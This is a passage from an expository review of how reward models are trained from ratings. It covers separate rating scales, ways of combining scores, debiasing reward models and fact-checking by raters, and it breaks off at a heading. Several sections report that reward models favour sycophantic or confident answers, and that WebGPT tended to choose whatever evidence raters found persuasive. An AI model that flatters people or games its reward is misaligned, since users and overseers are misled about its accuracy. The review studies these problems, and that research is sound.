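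Higher agreement also came partly from discarding ratings. If the first three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, NVIDIA recruited two more and kept the three ratings that were closest together. The vendor removed some raters who consistently disagreed with others, and about half of all annotations never reached the final dataset. This is a sensible way to filter out careless work, but it can also discard accurate ratings. Suppose two raters give a confident, false answer a 4 for helpfulness, and a third looks up the claim and gives it a 1. If the two additional raters also miss the error and give it a 4, the procedure discards the rating from the only person who checked the claim.

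The same raters also compared the two answers directly (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). After filling in the scales, they had to say which answer was better and by how much, with no option for a tie, and give a reason. They could also reject both answers as invalid. Their preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two answers had equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

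A five-point scale is coarse, so two answers that both deserve a 3 may still differ in quality. Raters could also choose between them by which has the more pleasant tone. Scoring the answers first probably makes raters think about correctness before they choose, much like the questions about evidence that Sparrow's raters answered. But all raters followed the same order, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the order changed anyone's choice.

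### Scales for tone itself

OpenAssistant's volunteers scored tone separately from overall quality, rating messages on five-point scales from rude to polite, serious to humorous, ordinary to creative, and violent to harmless. The project's stated aims left out correctness, but according to the full guidelines in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, "factual accuracy and helpfulness are first and foremost" when judging quality. Raters were supposed to research the facts and skip an answer if they couldn't determine whether it was valid.

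The guidelines also rank a reply that admits to not knowing below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. This rule would have settled Anthropic's presidential election example, in which the reward model scored invented numbers above an admission of ignorance. However, the guidelines do not rank factual accuracy above helpfulness.

The OpenAssistant project defined quality as how well a message follows the guidelines, which tell the assistant to be polite and friendly. Raters who followed these instructions would therefore count politeness twice, once on its own scale and once in the quality score. Wang and colleagues analyzed the OpenAssistant scores for HelpSteer and found that quality had a correlation of 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humor, so volunteers evidently did not give high marks for jokes alone. The analysis gives no figure for politeness, which is closer to warmth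 than creativity or humor is.

A tone scale is useful even if the developer doesn't want to reward tone. Developers can use it to check whether annotators give polite answers higher correctness scores than a fact-check supports. They can also use it to find pairs in which the correct answer is the colder one, which are the most useful pairs for training a reward model.

To separate tone from correctness, a tone scale has to record how much of a particular tone is present. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) includes a five-point scale that runs from insults and threats at 1 to polite, respectful or neutral language at 5. A calm answer and a gushing one would both get a 5, so the scale can detect rudeness but not flattery. It also describes the tone of the best answers as "polite, factual, and professional", which could lead raters to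 take off points for tone when the facts are wrong.

The humor scale in *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likable assistants are, measures whether the humor suits the user. An assistant that jokes constantly with a user who enjoys it could get the same top score as one that never jokes with a user who doesn't. This is a good way to judge a personal assistant, but it is less useful for finding out whether jokes affect correctness scores, because the humor score does not show how many jokes there were.

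Scores for manner can be fairly distinct from scores for substance. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) analyzes ratings of 776 conversations with seven AI models. Naturalness correlated at 0.52 with how well the model understood the user and at 0.53 with how effectively it completed the task. These were the lowest correlations between any two scales, while quality and effectiveness correlated at 0.79. Even 0.52 is a considerable overlap, and it has the same possible explanations as the overlap in HelpSteer.

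PRISM provides further evidence that separate ratings overlap but still differ. Its participants rated their favorite answer in each conversation on seven qualities, including factuality, fluency, creativity and safety. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people perceived longer answers as more factual. The density of numbers and names, which might indicate factual content, was almost unrelated to perceived factuality. However, the question asked whether an answer was "factual and informative", so longer answers may have partly deserved their higher ratings.

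Chen and colleagues also averaged the ratings for each of 21 AI models and found that models rated highly on one quality tended to be rated highly on the others. People who said that a certain quality was important to them gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong in that quality. This association averaged 0.93 when the researchers matched each priority with the right quality and −0.06 when they deliberately mismatched them. A general impression alone would have produced similar associations in both cases. The separate scores therefore contain different information, although averages over many people do not show how well any one rater separates the scales.

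### Separate scores from AI raters

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied separate scales to a much larger set of answers by using GPT-4 as the rater. GPT-4 scored 255,864 answers to 63,967 prompts from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The honesty scale measures whether a model knows what it does not know and expresses uncertainty accordingly, so it covers confidence, which HelpSteer's scales leave out.

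The researchers wrote a description for each score, showed GPT-4 all four answers to a prompt together and required a reason for every score. They also tried to prevent style from predicting quality. The 17 models that wrote the answers included larger and smaller members of the same families, which may write in a similar style but differ in ability, so a given style would appear in both good and bad answers. This does not separate the scores from each other, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that truthfulness and instruction-following remained strongly correlated.

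GPT-4 also gave each answer one overall score in a separate task. A reward model trained partly on the average of the four separate scores predicted human choices in four other datasets 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for one trained on the overall scores. Most of the difference came from one question-answering dataset, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate scores are more precise, but note that the difference could also arise because GPT-4 saw four answers at once when it gave the separate scores and only one when it gave the overall score. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of separating the scores.

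AI raters can separate questions far more thoroughly than any team of people could. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 AI raters compared pairs of answers on 87 qualities, including sycophancy and neutrality. Each rater judged each quality in two separate requests, one for each order of the answers. This took 182.7 million requests, which works out to 50,000 pairs. Separate requests prevent a rater's answer to one question from influencing its answer to the next. But the rater still reads the whole text each time, so a confident tone can affect its judgment of the facts.

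### Direct tests of separation

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, compared separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness with a single label for the same set of answers. For the separate labels, crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 kinds of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for each quality. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. For the single label, crowdworkers gave only one overall preference.

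Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness labels and 66.5% of harmlessness labels, but on only 61.7% of overall labels. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate labels, compared with less than 80% of the overall ones. This is probably because two people can see the same strengths and weaknesses and still disagree about which matters more, a disagreement that separate labels remove. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) later collected both kinds of label for the same answers and reports that models trained on the separate labels were better, although the training method also differed.

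These results concern harm, not tone. Separating the questions may help less with correctness than it did with harmlessness, because annotators can recognize instructions for a crime by reading the answer but can't tell a false date from a true one that way.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested correctness more directly. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions and edited them where necessary. Some versions were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some were correct but in poor English. Each came in lengths of about 100 and 50 words. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country (called experts in the study), GPT-4 and Claude-1.

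The judges first chose the better answer overall. In a second round, without Claude-1, they chose separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language, including grammar, clarity and tone. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of R points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400)).

Judging accuracy separately reversed GPT-4's ranking of two kinds of answers. When it gave an overall verdict, correct answers in broken English had a rating of 771 and fluent answers with several major errors had a rating of 861, so the fluent answer would be expected to win 63% of the time. When GPT-4 judged only accuracy, the ratings were 1018 and 794, so the correct answer would be expected to win 78% of the time.

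Crowdworkers showed no such improvement. The table gives the expected win rates for accuracy, calculated from the published ratings. Wu and Aji defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency, so two correct answers should tie on accuracy whatever their length.

| First answer against second | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long: correct against about three minor errors | 53% | 69% | 77% |
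| Short: correct against about three major errors | 51% | 81% | 91% |
| Both correct: long against short | 63% | 69% | 56% |

Crowdworkers barely distinguished correct answers from false ones, but they considered longer answers more accurate. Length counted about as much as three minor errors even for the experts, although their figures are less certain because they judged only 200 pairs. GPT-4 came closest to judging accuracy alone. Wu and Aji conclude that developers should be cautious about using crowdworkers at all.

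The comparison was somewhat unfair to the crowdworkers because they answered all three questions on one screen, while GPT-4 received each question in a separate request. When Wu and Aji put the three questions to GPT-4 together, its accuracy rating for correct answers in broken English fell from 1018 to 911. Long answers with one minor error also overtook short correct ones, despite instructions to judge each quality independently. Sunkavalli's AI raters showed a similar pattern when they scored essays. People may benefit from separate questions too, but Wu and Aji did not ask crowdworkers about accuracy alone.

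Separate requests did not completely isolate the scales. On the language scale, GPT-4 gave long correct answers a rating of 1415 and long answers with major factual errors only 995, although the researchers had added language mistakes to neither. GPT-4 may reasonably have found some of the false answers less clear because they were absurd, such as one that recommended "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Otherwise, the gap looks like a halo effect in the opposite direction, with factual errors lowering the language score.

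None of the 12 versions varied warmth or confidence, so the study shows how length and grammar affect accuracy scores but not how tone does. The closest evidence on tone is from Hosking's crowdworkers, who marked factual errors as a separate item and still missed more of them when an answer sounded assertive.

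## Turning separate ratings into one training signal

Even if raters judge correctness well on its own scale, tone can still influence the training signal when a developer combines the scores. Training usually needs one number for each answer or one winner for each pair, so a developer who has collected five scores must decide how much a gain in one quality offsets a loss in another.

### One pair of answers, two winners

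The simplest method is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k,

where each s is a score and each w is a weight. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained two reward models, with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, to predict all five of the raters' scores. They then searched for the weights that gave the best results on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons in which one answer counts as better.

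| Scale | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

Correctness has the largest weight in both models, and long answers lose points. But the weights were chosen for their results on one benchmark, not from a judgment about how much correctness should matter. They are also only loosely determined, because the scores for helpfulness and correctness are so similar that weight can shift between them with little effect on the benchmark result. For the larger model, using helpfulness alone lowered that result by only 1.0%.

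To train assistants with the 70B model, NVIDIA used a shorter formula:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

Suppose a user asks how the Berlin Wall opened in 1989. Answer A is accurate but flat and leaves out a minor point. Answer B is livelier and better organized, but wrongly states that Gorbachev ordered the opening. The scores below are invented, but they follow HelpSteer's definitions.

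| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5.05 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5.35 |

B has the higher weighted sum. A ranks higher under a strict order, which compares correctness first and uses the other scores only to break ties. B's pleasant tone affects its sum through the helpfulness and coherence scores, although none of the scales measures tone.

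A would have the higher weighted sum if the weight on correctness were above 1.10. With a weight above 4.4, a one-point lead in correctness would always decide the result, because the other two scores can differ by at most 4 points each and 4 × (0.65 + 0.45) = 4.4. A large enough weight therefore reproduces the strict order when scores are whole numbers.

A strict order is fragile, however, because reward models predict fractional scores. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on planning with strict priorities, defines the order so that even the smallest gain in the first objective outweighs a large gain in the second. An answer with a predicted correctness of 3.01 would beat one with 3.00 however badly it was written, and random prediction errors would decide many pairs.

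Treating small differences in correctness as ties can also create a cycle of preferences that no single reward score can reproduce. Suppose answers A, B and C have correctness scores of 4.0, 3.4 and 2.8, each is more pleasant than the one before, and tone decides whenever the correctness gap is 0.7 or less. B then beats A on tone and C beats B on tone, but A beats C on correctness. OpenAI's exception for much more helpful answers that are only slightly less truthful can produce the same result. Fixed categories, such as "contains a false claim" and "contains none", avoid this problem.

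Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, ranked honesty strictly above helpfulness to build training pairs without human labels. A language model scored its own answers on both qualities. The more honest answer was preferred, and helpfulness decided ties. On an honesty test judged by GPT-4o, training raised the honesty score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 6.30 to 7.75 out of 10, while its helpfulness score hardly changed (7.75 to 7.83).

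The result is weak evidence about the order itself, because the researchers kept only prompts for which the model's final, revised answer beat all its earlier attempts on both qualities, and such an answer wins under any positive weights. They also gave each pair more influence the more the two answers differed in total score. If one answer scores 8 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness and the other scores 5 and 8, the totals are equal and the pair has no influence. The method can therefore ignore some of the pairs for which a strict order matters most.

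### Thresholds and two reward models

A threshold is less demanding than a strict order. In the version that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe, a secondary reward counts only if the primary one is high enough:

secondary reward = its usual value if primary reward ≥ t, otherwise 0.

With a correctness threshold of 3, answer A about the Berlin Wall still scores 5.05 points, while answer B scores only its 1.6 points for correctness. When two answers are both above the threshold, the one with the better manner can still score higher.

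Liu and colleagues recommend this approach when one reward is much easier to earn than another, because a model in training often optimizes for the easier one regardless of the weights. In their experiments, a threshold improved the more important quality further than a larger weight did. They tested qualities such as accuracy and length in mathematics, not tone. The argument should also apply to tone, because sounding warm is presumably easier to learn than being right.

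Meta used a threshold to join Llama 2's two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety:

R = R_safety if the prompt is marked as risky or R_safety < 0.15, otherwise R_helpfulness.

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. As a further safeguard, Meta marked risky prompts in advance and had the safety model score every answer to them. A developer could use the same rule with a correctness model, but any false answer that passed the threshold would go to the helpfulness model, which might reward it for its tone.

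Touvron and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes conflict, which may make it hard for a single model to learn both. Each model did better on its own kind of comparison. On helpfulness, the helpfulness model chose correctly 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety, the gap was much smaller, with the helpfulness model at 62.8% and the safety model at 64.5%, perhaps partly because Meta trained both models on some of each kind of data. The published results do not include a single model trained for both, so the benefit of the split remains uncertain.

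### A separate reward for facts

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave factual accuracy its own reward. Workers read answers to questions alongside passages containing the relevant facts. They marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with false or unverifiable claims, and missing information. The researchers trained one reward model on each type of error and combined them:

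reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness.

Factuality adds 1 for each sentence without an error and subtracts 1 for each sentence with one. Relevance does the same for smaller segments, while completeness is a single score for the whole answer. Another term, common in this kind of training, penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original model.

For comparison, the same workers also chose between whole answers, and the researchers trained a second assistant on those choices. Both kinds of labeling took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, the assistant trained with separate rewards made fewer factual errors. Workers rated its answers better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, although only the other assistant was trained on overall preferences.

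Removing the factuality reward cut the share of sentences that the factuality model classified as error-free from 82.5% to 64.0%, below the assistant's 73.5% before this stage of training. The assistant's answers became more relevant, but it stopped drawing on the passages and made things up.

The other weights also affected accuracy. The table shows the results when Wu and colleagues changed only the relevance weight and kept the factuality weight at 0.5.

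| Weight on relevance | Sentences judged free of factual errors | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 75 |
| 0.3 | 81.6% | 99 |
| 0.2 | 86.0% | 110 |

A high relevance weight discouraged the assistant from quoting background from the passages, and it then made more mistakes. So a developer cannot predict the assistant's accuracy from the correctness weight alone. The same factuality model supplied both the reward and the percentages in this table, and it classified only 78% of sentences correctly. However, human error counts supported the main comparison.

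Adding up rewards across sentences lets true statements compensate for a false one. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The response wrongly says that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. Its rewards total 0.9 despite the error. Correcting the first sentence would raise the total to 1.9, so training still favors the correct answer. But each additional true and relevant sentence earns 0.8, so two of them more than make up for the error.

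### How training can undo the weights

The weights can also lose their intended effect during training. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With two answers, the better one always gets 0.71 and the worse one −0.71, however large the original difference.

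Suppose correctness and warmth are each scored 0 or 1, and the developer gives correctness twice the weight of warmth. GRPO adds the weighted rewards and then rescales the sum. Liu and colleagues propose rescaling each reward separately and then adding the weighted results. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows the training signal for the answer with the higher total, before a final adjustment across prompts.

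| Difference between the two answers | Added first (GRPO) | Rescaled separately |
|---|---|---|
| One is correct, equal warmth | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| One is warm, equal correctness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One is correct, the other warm | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One is both correct and warm | 0.71 | 2.12 |

Under GRPO, warmth alone influences the model as strongly as correctness alone, so the double weight only determines which one prevails when they conflict. Larger groups preserve more of the differences, though GRPO still merges many distinct combinations. The proposed method raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 6.3% compared with GRPO, but the experiments did not include tone.

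In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used the goodness formula, which weights correctness most heavily, to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. A second assistant learned directly from pairs chosen by helpfulness score alone, and its score rose to 0.632. The researchers suspect that the first assistant got worse at multiple-choice questions because it saw few of them in training. If so, the drop reflects the test's format more than the assistant's truthfulness, but the heavy weight on correctness did not prevent it.

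### Requesting high scores

SteerLM, the method for which NVIDIA collected the HelpSteer ratings, can train an assistant without adding the scores together. A developer first trains a model to predict the scores, then uses it to label a large collection of answers. The assistant learns to write each answer given the prompt and that answer's scores. After training, the developer requests the scores they want, such as 4 for correctness and 0 for toxicity. An optional last step trains the assistant further on its own best answers, but Wang and colleagues left it out because it helped little.

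This keeps the qualities adjustable after training. Raising the requested verbosity lengthened answers from about 420 to 1,125 characters on average. But requesting a 4 for correctness cannot give the assistant knowledge it lacks. The assistant learns what highly rated answers look like, so if raters scored confident answers too high on correctness, requesting a 4 may also make its answers sound more confident.

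The original method also doesn't ensure that answers match the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0, introduced with HelpSteer2, addresses this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | scores, prompt) ∝ P(scores | answer, prompt) × P(answer | prompt).

An answer becomes more likely if the score predictor predicts the requested scores for it and an ordinary language model would plausibly write it. The correction still depends on the score predictor, and therefore on the original ratings.

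Wang and colleagues trained versions of the first SteerLM assistant, each with one attribute left out, to see what each scale contributed. GPT-4 graded the versions' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. Reading grade is a formula's estimate of the level of US schooling a reader would need.

| Attribute left out | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
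| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 8.66 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 8.57 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 8.99 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 8.27 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 8.02 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 8.33 |

When trained without the correctness ratings, the assistant had the lowest MT-Bench score and wrote the most complex text. Removing the helpfulness ratings slightly improved its TruthfulQA score. Wang and colleagues conclude that training only for helpfulness can make a model less correct, and they warn about complex-sounding answers with little basis in fact.

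The evidence for this is weak. Each row describes a single training run. Leaving out verbosity lowered the TruthfulQA score almost three times as much as leaving out correctness, which would be odd if the test mainly reflected the correctness ratings. The gain from leaving out helpfulness, 0.014, is small enough to be chance. Both benchmarks date from 2023 or earlier, and the experiment measured the behavior of trained models, not whether the raters' labels were right.

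### Ratings and choices from the same raters

A developer who plans to combine separate scores into one number could instead ask raters which answer is better. HelpSteer2-Preference allows a fair comparison of the two methods because it has both ratings and choices for the same answers. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each type of data, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For some models, they multiplied the usual loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better".

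| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

A final adjustment raised the best result to 94.1. Ratings and choices worked about equally well as long as the training used the strength of preference, and they worked best together. Keeping the five attributes separate did not improve the overall score. Separation could still help against tone, because helpfulness and correctness ratings were almost identical in this dataset, so the model trained on helpfulness alone also learned much of the information in the correctness ratings. RewardBench also does not report results for pairs in which the worse answer is warmer. In its category for telling good answers from excellent ones, the model with five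 attributes was slightly ahead, at 85.5 against 84.2.

Separate ratings make thresholds easier to set. A model trained on ratings usually predicts values between 0 and 4, and each value has a definition. The best model trained on choices gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with scores for other answers to the same prompt. Meta set a threshold on a safety model trained on choices, but it needed separate labels for safe and unsafe answers to measure how well the threshold worked.

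### Reward models corrected for flattery

Developers can also try to correct the reward model itself, much as Arena corrects its leaderboard for style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five traits: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each trait, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the trait, then rewrote that version to remove it. In one example, the sycophantic version praises an "insightful question" about exercise. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

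Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. They chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while AI raters chose it about 75–85%. Reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given trait, added the trait to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. Averaged over the five traits, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the models had already rewarded sycophancy less than people did.

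Whether that is a failure depends on the goal. In the study, any departure from the human majority counts as an error, but a developer who wants to keep tone out of the reward may prefer a model that favors praise less than people do. But flattery appeared only in the losing answers of the new pairs, so the model could learn to penalize a friendly answer even when it is the more accurate one. Including pairs in which the warmer answer wins because it is correct would guard against this.

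Other corrections change what the reward model represents internally. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) created training data in which "Yes, you are right" tended to accompany correct answers, then weakened or reversed that link in testing. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. The corrected model, which is designed to separate agreement from the rest of the answer, performed better after the change. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also reports a benefit from debiasing in a test with flattering but wrong answers.

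Results on existing reward models are less consistent. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed the internal signal that distinguishes agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing. The table shows how often a reward model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one because the user suggested it.

| Reward model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, BigBench | 54.5% | 30.2% |
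| Skywork-Llama-8B, BigBench | 30.5% | 17.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, school mathematics | 75.6% | 88.7% |

The same change made the AllenAI model better on general knowledge but worse at mathematics, so a developer would have to test such a correction on each kind of question. Knowing which trait to correct is also hard. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that reward models may favor sycophantic answers partly for their encouraging style, not only for their agreement with the user.

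*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward into separate terms. One measures how far the model's answer shifts from its unpressured answer when the user appeals to authority. Another rewards factual correctness, but only in mathematics and physics, where the researchers can check the answer. On subjective questions, the formula drops the correctness term and shifts its weight to resisting pressure.

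## Checking facts before rating

Weights, thresholds and corrected reward models all depend on someone having judged correctness well. A verification step is meant to improve that judgment by having the rater check an answer's claims, using sources, tools or specialist knowledge, before choosing. In the toy model of a single choice, this raises d, the chance of noticing the error, while a ranking rule raises w_c, the weight on whatever difference in correctness the rater perceives.

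The two remedies are worth more together than apart. In that model, a rater is more likely than not to choose the correct answer if

d > h + w_t / w_c.

For the rater who was worse at spotting errors (d = 0.3, h = 0.4, w_t = 0.5, w_c = 2), the right side is 0.65. A truth-first rule that doubles w_c lowers it to 0.525, still far above d. The rule made this rater's choices worse. Once a check raises d to 0.9, the same rule raises the probability of a correct choice from 0.622 to 0.818. A developer with raters like this should therefore pay for the check before writing the rule.

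### Answers that come with sources

One way to make checking easier is to have the model supply the evidence. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, save quotations from the pages it visited and write an answer based on them. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. OpenAI's raters then compared two answers, each with its own quotations, in seven steps:

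1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should go unanswered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy those references are.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well supported and how relevant it is.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two on unsupported and irrelevant information, on useful information and on coherence.
7. Choose the more useful answer overall.

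For the last step, OpenAI gave raters a rough order of priorities: unsupported information first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then extra help, coherence and irrelevant material. This is close to a truth-first ranking rule, but raters applied it after going through the claims one by one. They did not have to do their own research, which OpenAI considered too difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge.

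A comparison took about ten minutes on average, and OpenAI paid by the hour, so raters had no financial reason to rush. For most of the project, OpenAI required the full procedure in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, raters could go straight to the final choice. Comparing the final choices in the two groups would test whether the extra steps change them. Toward the end, OpenAI required ratings for unsupported information and coherence in every comparison.

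The reward model learned only from the final choice. Nakano and colleagues tried training it to predict some of the other ratings too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's raters, who had no sources to consult. The sources may still have been useful, since the questions were different and agreement is a poor measure of correctness.

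DeepMind's GopherCite attaches a short, word-for-word quotation to each answer so that the rater doesn't have to search a whole web page. A bare link is a weak safeguard, since Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with dead links. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), raters first judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. A quotation supported an answer if it gave enough evidence to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer that the rater already knew was false did not count as supported. The rater then picked the better answer or called a tie. DeepMind later asked Sparrow's raters similar questions.

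In GopherCite, the checks also affected training directly. For the first stage, DeepMind used only answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. The reward model then learned from about 33,000 pairs to predict both that verdict and the rater's preference. DeepMind took these labels only from raters whose preferences matched the researchers' own on at least 85% of a test set.

### Supported but false

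With the best version of GopherCite for each type of question, raters judged 80% of its answers to short factual questions and 67% of its longer explanations to be both plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, the figure was 59%. But when raters judged the same answers for truth, with the test's correct and incorrect answers in front of them, they found only 22% both truthful and informative. The original model, without any quotations, scored 21%.

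Some of the gap comes from taking sources too literally. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew these claims were untrue, yet they marked them as supported. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages this, since hardly any web page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. A true answer may have no source to quote, and a rater judging support will then favor a false answer that has one.

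References can also make an answer sound better than it is. Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's answers seem more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because of their citations, and that people may rely on them too much. In the toy model, a reference raises d for a rater who reads it and may raise h for a rater who sees it without reading it.

Providing sources also didn't stop raters from choosing by presentation. When DeepMind compared GopherCite with popular Reddit answers that contained links, raters often went by an answer's structure rather than its content. One said it was hard to decide when both answers gave much the same information in different words. Choosing by structure is reasonable if both answers are right, but a rater who has missed an error will also think both are right.

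Training on such choices also rewards the model for selecting whatever evidence raters find convincing. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions behind a question. When someone asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, apparently based on an unreliable source. Both teams suggest having a second model look for evidence against the answer. That would help particularly with cherry-picked studies, where the quotation is accurate but misleading because of what it leaves out.

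### Search and code tools

A rater can instead look for evidence other than what the answering model chose to present. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI raters tools for this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* The system first decides whether a tool would help. For factual text, it splits each answer into single claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, and searches the web for support. For programs, it runs the code and can write extra tests. A language model then uses the results to choose between the two answers. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI rater makes the choice.

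The table shows how often the choice was correct. The short prompt asked which answer was better, while the detailed prompt also told the rater to write its own answer first.

| Task | AI rater | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 71% |
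| Hard programming problems | Detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

The detailed prompt alone brought most of the improvement on factual answers. Writing an answer before reading the others may be an easy way to verify them, though the two prompts also differed in other ways. The best AI raters with search did somewhat better than three non-expert human raters, who chose correctly about 77% of the time when they did not call a tie.

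This part of the experiment reveals little about tone. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, and the researchers then inserted errors into one, so the two probably sounded much alike. The programming result is more interesting because the raters without tools did worse than chance. They preferred GPT-4's failed programs to solutions that worked, perhaps because AI raters favor text that resembles their own. Running the code reversed that preference, although what had attracted the raters was presumably a style of programming, not warmth or confidence.

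Tools do not always help. On hard school mathematics, the raters with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the detailed prompt without tools was more accurate than any of them. On simple programming tasks, where good AI raters were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 wrong choices on other kinds of task. The system had picked an unsuitable tool in nine of them, and in 18 the rater was wrong with or without tools. The fact-checker also relies on a language model to interpret search results, so a persuasive but unreliable page could mislead it. Current models are much better at searching and programming than the ones tested, so these percentages are out of date as a measure of what AI raters can do.

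In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the AI company Skywork tested a similar idea with people. The same annotators labeled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, and Skywork then trained a reward model on each set. Each model's score is an average over several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before the new labels | 71.0 |
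| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 |

Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine for any task that involved checking facts, and had to get a language model to run code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the decision themselves. The protocol raised the average score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for unaided labeling. The three sets of pairs were not perfectly matched, and models trained on them in an earlier test differed by up to 0.6 points. The unaided gain may therefore not be real, but the protocol's gain is too large to dismiss. It is the best evidence in this group that checking improves human labels. However, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from searching and how much from the AI assistants, and the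 average score does not isolate tone.

### Specialist raters

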